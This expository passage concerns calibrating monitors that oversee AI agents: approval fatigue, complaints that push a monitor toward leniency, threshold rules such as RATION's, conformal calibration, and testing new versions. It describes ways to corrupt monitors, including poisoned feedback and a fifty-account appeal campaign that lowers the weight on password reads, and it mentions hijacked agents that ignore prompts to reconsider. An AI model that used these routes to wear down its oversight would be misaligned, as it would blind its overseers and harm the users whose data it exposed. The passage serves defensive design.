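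*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that the software asked them about, depending on how it chose which actions to ask about. That is better than 86%, but a monitor that treated each approval as correct would still learn to allow a lot of overreach.

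For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They conclude that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, and that permission systems should not treat them as stable preferences. They also note that a refusal can be ambiguous, because the user may object to one command or to the whole approach. Some systems already learn from such decisions. Hedwig, for example, uses developers' choices and feedback to decide when a coding agent should ask for more input.

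Users may also not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the code inside, so a user who clicks "yes" has judged only the name.

A reviewer's finding should therefore influence thresholds and weights much more than an override does, and an override with a stated reason should count for more than one without. The finding must also identify the error. In Entra, for example, an administrator who clears an agent can tell the system either to avoid similar alarms or to keep raising them. A monitor that adjusted the same way in both cases would sometimes make the wrong change.

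### How complaints make a monitor too lenient

A monitor that never intervened would receive no complaints. If a company adjusted its monitor only in response to successful challenges, each correction would make the monitor intervene less, and nothing would make it intervene more. The number of reversals would fall, which could look like progress.

The company therefore has to look for missed harm deliberately. Reports from third parties can help, such as one from a customer whose password an agent leaked. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed reports set a maximum on the share of harm that a system catches. With *T* correct interventions and *C* confirmed misses, the share is at most

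*T* / (*T* + *C*).

A platform with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses catches at most 87.7% of harmful posts, even if every removal was right. This maximum holds however few of the affected people complain, because more reports can only lower it. For agents, *C* would depend on whether third parties had somewhere to send a report, and many do not.

Attackers can also supply false feedback. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to try to teach Gmail's filter that such messages were legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

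Even a small share of false data may be enough to corrupt a monitor. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. An attacker could also stop a chosen victim from receiving particular messages. Someone could use the same method to turn a monitor against a competitor's agent. Bursztein advises against linking complaints directly to penalties, because attackers will use complaints against innocent people.

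Reviewing every challenge stops false reports but not a more patient attack that uses true ones. Suppose an attacker opens fifty accounts and runs harmless agents that read many passwords at night. The monitor stops them, the attacker appeals, and reviewers correctly reverse each intervention. Because the attacker chose which cases the monitor learns from, enough reversals lower the weight on password reads, and the attacker can then start stealing passwords.

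Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving later ones less weight. An attacker with fifty accounts can get around a per-account limit, so the shop's supplier should also group accounts that share a payment card or an address. An audit sample is harder to manipulate because the attacker cannot choose what goes into it, although enough accounts would still affect it.

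### A threshold that rises without a finding of error

Some software raises its thresholds without any review. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, built a system that monitors how much an agent does during a task. It counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact a third party, and the tokens (pieces of text) it uses. The threshold for each count is the 95th percentile from earlier harmless runs of similar tasks, so 5% of those runs exceeded it.

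If new tasks resemble the old ones, between 5% and 15% of harmless runs should exceed at least one of three such thresholds. When a run exceeds a threshold, RATION holds the agent's next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It also multiplies that threshold by 1.5 so that the same interruption isn't immediately repeated.

A threshold of 20 tool calls rises to 30 after one intervention, 45 after two and 67.5 after three, which is 3.4 times the original, even though nobody has established that any of the three interventions was a mistake. A hijacked agent that ignores the request to reconsider gets the same increase as a harmless agent with a long task.

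RATION builds a separate policy for each task, and the increase appears to last only for that task, so it is less risky than it sounds. Other limits stay fixed. If the user has named one recipient for an email or set a maximum payment, RATION blocks any other recipient or larger payment, however often the agent tries. It also keeps a fixed list of permitted tools for each kind of task.

The movable thresholds seem to add some protection. On AgentDyn, one of four benchmarks, adding them to the fixed limits reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of users' tasks that agents completed while under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecom part of another benchmark, DTap, the thresholds did not change the rate of successful attacks, and agents completed slightly more tasks. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the 1.5 multiplier.

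The rule is a reasonable way to avoid interrupting an agent repeatedly, but using it to learn thresholds would be dangerous. If the shop carried the increases over from one task to the next, ten interventions would multiply a threshold by about 58, whether or not the agents had been harmless. An increase should outlast the task only if a reviewer's finding supports it.

### Testing a new version against known harm

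Suppose the audit sample and the appeals agree, and the shop wants to raise its threshold from 70 to 74. Complaints can show how many harmless agents the change would spare. The shop also needs a set of known harmful cases, not used to choose the new threshold, to find out how many harmful agents the change would let through.

OpenAI tests the safety of Auto-review on synthetic dangerous cases because, according to Trębacz and colleagues, ordinary traffic contains too few real ones.

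A set of harmful cases can also determine the maximum threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains one method, conformal calibration. Suppose the shop has 99 harmful cases and is willing to miss at most 5% of harmful actions. It ranks the 99 cases by risk score and uses the fifth-lowest score as its threshold. If a new harmful action comes from the same source as the 99, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5%.

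That chance is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the shop might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a worse result. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the error rate within the limit with high probability. This version leads to a more cautious threshold and usually needs more labelled cases. Neither version protects against an attacker who changes methods after the shop has collected its examples.

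The same approach can limit false positives. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets thresholds for four responses to a suspicious email, from clearing it automatically to blocking it without human review, and limits how many legitimate emails can reach each level. In a test where 2% of emails were phishing, false positives fell from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. If the shop's limit on missed harm requires a threshold of at most 65 and its limit on false positives requires at least 72, no threshold satisfies both. The shop then needs better signals, such as the calendar.

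After Anthropic improved Claude Code's classifier against one set of attacks, Apollo Research tested it on a second set that Anthropic never had access to. This guards against a classifier that has merely learned to recognise the first set. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A better version can still make new mistakes. If the old version had caught 88 of 100 attacks, the rates in the second test imply that the new one would catch about six of the 12 that the old one missed, but miss nearly two of the 88 that it caught. A company that tested only the old failures would not notice these new misses. After making a monitor more lenient, the shop should likewise test it on harmful cases that the old version caught, as well as harmless ones that the old version stopped.

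The number of cases also matters. If the new version catches all of 100 harmful cases, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. The shop might limit each change to a few points and wait for another audit before making the next. It can also run the new version alongside the old one for a month without letting the new one act, and have reviewers examine the cases where the two disagree. Bursztein recommends this comparison for spam filters, along with a fixed set of good and bad examples that every new version must classify correctly. After August 2015, the exchanges similarly tested new price bands on past trading data.

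The shop should number each version and keep the old one ready to use. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty instructions for Auto-review within four days because it still had the previous ones. The shop should decide in advance what would make it return to the old version, for example two confirmed thefts that version 4 would have stopped and version 5 allowed. It would then need to check what the agents did while version 5 was in use, because restoring the old threshold would not undo a password leak that had already happened.
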